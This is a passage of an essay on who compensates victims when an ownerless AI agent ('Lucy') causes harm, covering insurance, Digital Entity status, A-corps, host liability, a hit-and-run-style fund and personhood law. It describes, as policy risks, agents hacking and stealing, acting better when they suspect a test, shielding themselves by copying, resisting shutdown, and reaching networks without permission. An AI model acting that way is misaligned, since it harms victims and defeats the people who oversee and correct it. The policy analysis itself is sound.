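Even if credit records deterred most ownerless agents, they wouldn't repay the victims of the rest. A company that Lucy hacked could add a complaint to Lucy's record, but it would still have lost its money. Compensation would have to come from Lucy's own wallet, from Lucy's host, or from a larger group through insurance or a compensation fund.

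### A $20,000 wallet

Suppose Lucy has $20,000 and does $1 million of damage. Lucy would be judgment-proof, because even if a court could take all $20,000, the victims would get back only 2 cents for each dollar they lost.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this also weakens deterrence, because owing more than you have is no worse than owing exactly what you have. Suppose one of Lucy's jobs has a 1% chance of causing the $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $10,000, but Lucy's expected loss is only $200, which is 1% of its wallet. A precaution that cut the risk to 0.1% would prevent $9,000 of expected harm but reduce Lucy's expected loss by only $180. If the precaution cost $500, Lucy would have no financial reason to take it.

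Lucy might also never be caught. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, treat this as a separate problem, because limited assets cap what a wrongdoer can pay, while a chance of escape reduces expected liability in proportion. Both apply to Lucy, so if victims could identify it only one time in ten, its expected loss would fall from $200 to $20.

One common remedy is compulsory insurance. The table shows what would happen if Lucy had to insure itself for the full $1 million and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out.

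| | No insurance | Insurer can check the precaution | Insurer can't check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucy's expected cost without the precaution | $200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| What the precaution saves Lucy | $180 | $9,000 | Nothing |
| What the victims receive after an accident | $20,000 | $1 million | $1 million |

Insurance pays the victims in both cases, but it makes Lucy more careful only if the insurer can reward care with a lower premium. Otherwise it makes Lucy less careful, since its wallet is no longer at risk. An insurer might find an agent easier to check than a human driver, because it could run a copy of the agent through thousands of test jobs. But the agent might behave better when it suspected a test, or change its software afterwards.

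Lucy would also have trouble affording the premium. On the rough budget used earlier, it made $137 a month, so it would need more than six years to earn $10,000. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, points out that such requirements can exclude people whose activity does more good than harm, because they have too little money. A rule that everyone must own a minimum amount has the same drawback. Excluding ownerless agents matters less than excluding people, because an agent with an owner could usually do the same work.

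### Making the agent pay

At present nobody can sue Lucy, because the law treats AI systems as objects. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that when an object causes harm, courts look for a person behind it. Property can be the defendant in a lawsuit, but nobody blames the property. In an 1828 American case, the defendant was 422 casks of wine, but only so that the court could decide who should have them.

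A court might deal with Lucy's wallet in a similar way. It would need the secret key, which could well be among the files on Lucy's rented server. So the victims might get their $20,000 under existing law, but the other $980,000 would still be missing.

Lopez has proposed something much more ambitious than the op-ed's credit system. Lopez, in *AI Legal Personhood*, calls it Digital Entity status. An AI with this status would own itself, hold property, sign contracts and answer for its own decisions in court. No human could own shares in it or dissolve it. It would get there in four steps:

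1. Assessors observe it for months. It has to act consistently as if it wants to go on existing, and show that it understands contracts and property.
2. It registers with a public authority and declares its resources.
3. It buys liability insurance suited to its work, such as malpractice cover for a medical AI.
4. It starts under restrictions, such as a cap on the size of its transactions, which the authorities relax if it behaves well.

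The insurance is the most important step for victims, since an AI's own savings could easily be too small. But Lopez leaves its pricing outside the paper's scope and expects the market to develop much as cyber insurance did. Insurers would start with almost no record of past claims.

A more serious problem is that the agent has to sign up, as with a registry, and one that planned to rob people would be unlikely to volunteer for months of assessment. Digital Entity status would therefore mostly cover the agents least likely to need it, unless hosts refused to serve agents without it.

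The assessment also rewards agents for trying to preserve themselves, a trait that makes them hard to switch off. Lopez thinks legal protection would have the opposite effect, because an AI that nobody could delete without good reason would have less need to resist a temporary shutdown. That could be true of an agent that trusted the protection, but one that hadn't qualified yet would still have a reason to show assessors how much it wanted to survive.

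Victims could also go unpaid when an agent copies itself. Under Lopez's proposal, a copy starts under the same restrictions as its creator and has to build its own reputation. But Lopez doesn't say that the creator must pay for damage its copy does. An agent with plenty of money could use a copy that has none to do something dangerous, and the victims might be able to sue only the copy.

### Which AI is the defendant?

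*How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, begins with a story about this problem. In 2030, you let an AI agent speed up your home internet. It makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out small, cheap agents to test nearby networks. Three months later, two FBI agents tell you that your house has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody will admit to running the agent that approved the connection. It isn't clear how many AIs were involved.

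Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that AIs run but humans own. It would identify a defendant as follows:

1. The human owners put their names on a public register and give a secret key to an AI manager.
2. The manager can issue tokens with limited powers to other AIs. One token might let an AI spend up to $100, while another might only let it read network settings.
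3. A bank or customer checks each token against the register before dealing with the AI that presents it.
4. The law treats anything an AI does with a valid key or token as an act of the A-corp. If that act causes harm, the victim sues the A-corp.

The court therefore doesn't have to count the AIs or decide whether a copy is the same agent as the original. The managing AI has good reason to choose its helpers carefully, because one bad choice could cost the A-corp everything it owns. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps that choose badly to run out of money, leaving those whose AIs work towards compatible goals.

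This should work well for contracts, since a bank can refuse to deal with an AI that has no valid token. It works less well for hacking, because an agent can break into a company without showing its token. The victim would then need other evidence linking the agent to an A-corp. The token used to rent the server might provide that evidence, but it could also lead to another victim, as many of the trails did in the Hugging Face attack.

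An A-corp can also have too little money to pay a judgment. Arbel and colleagues would generally limit its owners' losses to what they had put in, partly to encourage people to use A-corps. If an A-corp had only $20,000, a victim could get more from its owners by proving, for instance, that they had given it too little money for its activities or had used it for fraud. Owners and developers would also remain liable for their own negligence. Arbel and colleagues are open to stricter rules for owners if these prove necessary in practice.

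The biggest limitation for Lucy's victims is that an A-corp must have human owners, so Lucy couldn't become one unless a person agreed to own it. Arbel and colleagues argue that a runaway without an A-corp would be "effectively unbanked", because sellers of computing power would prefer customers whose contracts they could enforce. But a host paid in advance has little to enforce. Arbel and colleagues don't think voluntary adoption will be enough, and suggest that the law may eventually have to require A-corps for capable agents. Such a law could make it harder for Lucy to rent a server, but it wouldn't compensate the people Lucy had already harmed.

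### Making the host pay

Lucy's host probably has more money than Lucy and is easier to find. It can also ask who its customers are and switch off the dangerous ones. Shavell explains that making someone other than the wrongdoer liable reduces risk when that party has assets to lose and some control over the wrongdoer, as a host often does.

Suppose one in 10,000 anonymous customers does $1 million of damage each month. A host liable for that damage would expect to pay $100 a month per anonymous customer, and would have to raise its prices by that much. If the figure were one in 1,000, the extra charge would be $1,000, more than Lucy's monthly income of $867. A customer that could show the host a reliable owner or an insurance policy might avoid the charge.

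The AI Rights Institute has two objections. The first is that making hosts liable gives the AI no incentive to behave. An example from Arbel and colleagues seems to support this: if a Walmart employee went on a murderous rampage and the law could punish only Walmart, it would do little to deter the employee. But Lucy needs a host to keep running, while the employee could survive without Walmart. A liable host could charge Lucy more if it had a bad record, or refuse to serve it at all. Host liability would therefore give hosts a reason to read the records, which would create much of the incentive that Lopez wants.

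The institute's other objection, that host liability would push the problem underground, is stronger. Lucy could move to a country without such a rule, or to computers it had hacked. But it could escape a bad credit record in the same ways, so this is hardly a reason to prefer a credit system alone. The institute also doesn't reject host liability completely. The same statement of beliefs says that if AI systems were liable, people who supplied computing power to malicious ones could be liable too. The disagreement may be about hosts that didn't know what their customers were doing.

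Automatic liability would be hard on those hosts, because they can't monitor everything on a rented server without looking at their customers' private data. A small host could itself be unable to pay the damages, while a large one might demand a passport from anyone who wanted to run a website. It seems fairer to make a host pay only if it skipped a basic identity check or ignored a credible complaint, but then the victims of an agent with a careful host would get nothing.

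### What Britain does about hit-and-run drivers

Victims of hit-and-run accidents have the same problem. Britain has required drivers to carry liability insurance since the 1930s, but this insurance doesn't help a pedestrian if the driver speeds away before anyone reads the number plate.

In 1946 the insurance industry set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau (MIB) under an agreement with the government. Every insurer that sells compulsory motor cover must belong to it and pay a levy, so law-abiding drivers ultimately pay through their premiums. At first the MIB dealt mainly with uninsured drivers, but a 1969 agreement set out rules for untraced ones as well. A hit-and-run claim works roughly like this:

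1. The victim applies to the MIB with whatever evidence there is, such as medical records and witness statements.
2. The MIB investigates and decides whether an untraced driver probably caused the injury.
3. If so, it generally works out the award on the same basis as a court would have done.
4. A victim who disagrees with the decision can appeal to an independent arbitrator.

If nobody can identify the vehicle, the MIB generally pays for damaged property only when somebody also suffered a significant injury. Otherwise people could damage their own cars and claim that an unidentified driver did it.

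A similar fund for AI agents could collect its levy from hosts and AI developers. If they had combined sales of $100 billion a year, for example, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million, enough to compensate a hundred victims who had each lost $1 million. The fund shouldn't require victims to prove that the agent had no owner, just as the MIB doesn't ask why a driver is untraced. The absence of an owner is hard to prove, and a victim is no better off if an owner exists but is hiding.

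Such a fund would still be harder to run than the MIB. Most of the losses would be money, data and staff time, so most claims would be open to the kind of fraud that worries the MIB. For example, a company that wiped its own database by mistake could blame an agent. The fund would also have to distinguish attacks by AI agents from ordinary hacking, which is difficult when criminals use AI too. It could pay for all untraced hacking, but the levy would then have to be much higher.

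Large losses might also arrive all at once. Car accidents happen mostly independently, so insurers can predict roughly how many there will be in a year. But a single weakness in popular software could let many agents steal from thousands of companies in one night. The fund would need either a limit on its payments or a government willing to cover any losses beyond what it could pay.

A flat levy wouldn't deter Lucy and would do little to change any host's behaviour. A levy that rose whenever investigators traced an attack to a host's servers would work better. The MIB also runs a database that police use to spot uninsured cars, which helps prevent some of the accidents it would otherwise pay for. An AI fund could similarly share reports about dangerous agents with hosts.

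Shavell points out that well-informed victims can insure themselves, so businesses don't have to wait for a fund. Many companies already buy cyber insurance, which can pay out even if no one identifies the hacker. But people whose savings Lucy had stolen probably wouldn't have a policy, and those who did would be paying for their own protection.

### Does the agent have to be a person?

In 2017 the European Parliament passed a resolution, by 396 votes to 123, asking the European Commission to consider compulsory insurance for robots, backed by a compensation fund. The resolution cited motor insurance as a model. It also suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause" (quoted in Ehrett, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*).

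The last idea got the most attention. In a 2018 open letter, more than 150 experts in AI, law and other fields told the Commission that it was inappropriate to make robots legal persons. They thought the Parliament had overestimated what robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because companies are directed by people. The Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems didn't need legal personality.

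The experts' point about companies applies to both proposals. An A-corp is fairly close to an ordinary company because it has human owners, while a Digital Entity has none. Alexander and colleagues distinguish between fictional persons, such as companies, which the law creates because they are useful, and natural persons, whose rights the law recognises because of what they are. Lopez compares Digital Entities to companies, but would also protect them from arbitrary deletion because they act as though they want to survive. That sounds more like a reason to treat them as natural persons, so it invites the argument about AI minds that Lopez hopes to avoid.

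In a late 2025 paper, Google DeepMind researchers treat personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and obligations that a society can divide up to solve practical problems, whether or not an AI is conscious. A legislature could let an AI's victims collect money from its wallet without giving the AI a right to go on running. The AI Rights Institute cites the paper to support its programme, but the same reasoning could support giving AI systems far fewer rights than Lopez wants.

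On liability, Ehrett mainly objects that personhood could protect AI companies when their systems cause harm. He prefers to treat AI as a tool and apply ordinary product liability to its makers. His objection is hard to dismiss because Lopez presents lower liability as a selling point in his paper. He tells companies that once a medical AI carries its own malpractice insurance, "your company's exposure plummets".

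That needn't hurt the patient if the insurance covers the whole loss. But if the AI has $1 million of cover and does $5 million of damage, the company that built it could keep its profits while the patient goes without the other $4 million. The company would also have less reason to make the AI safe. A legislature could fix much of this by holding the developer liable as well as the AI. Arbel and colleagues' proposal comes closer to this, since a human who negligently created a harmful AI couldn't use an A-corp as a defence.

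Some American legislators want to rule out AI personhood. Idaho and Utah have already passed laws against it. Ohio's House Bill 469 would forbid granting an AI "any form of legal personhood", stop AI systems from owning property, and make their owners or users responsible for harm. It was still a bill when Ehrett discussed it in April 2026, and it will lapse if the legislature hasn't passed it by the end of December. The bill would protect victims from a company that blamed its own AI, but it would do less for Lucy's victims, who have no owner to pursue.

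Legislators need a better argument for such bans than that AI isn't human. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* criticises these bans for relying on human genetics, which can't explain why companies are legal persons. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, notes in *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI* that US law has never had a single definition of a person. So the law could make Lucy a person, but its victims would gain little unless Lucy also had money or insurance. The MIB has compensated people for decades even though cars aren't legal persons.

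For an agent like Lucy, the most promising combination seems to be having the host pay if it was careless and a fund pay otherwise. Neither requires Lucy to apply for anything. The table compares this combination with the alternatives.

| Who pays | Who is deterred | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, from its wallet | The agent, but only up to what it owns | A court order and access to the wallet's key |
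| The agent and its insurer, under Digital Entity status | The agent, if the insurer can check how careful it is | Legal personhood, assessors, and insurers willing to cover AI |
| An A-corp | The AIs that run it and, up to their stake, its human owners | A new kind of company, a public register, and probably a law requiring its use |
| The host, if it was careless | The host and, through higher prices or refusal, the agent | A law on host liability and evidence tracing the attack to the host |
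| Hosts and developers, through a fund | Hosts, if those with worse records pay more | A compulsory levy and a body to judge claims |
| The victim's own insurer | Neither the agent nor its host, though the victim may improve its security | Nothing new for businesses, which can already buy cyber insurance |
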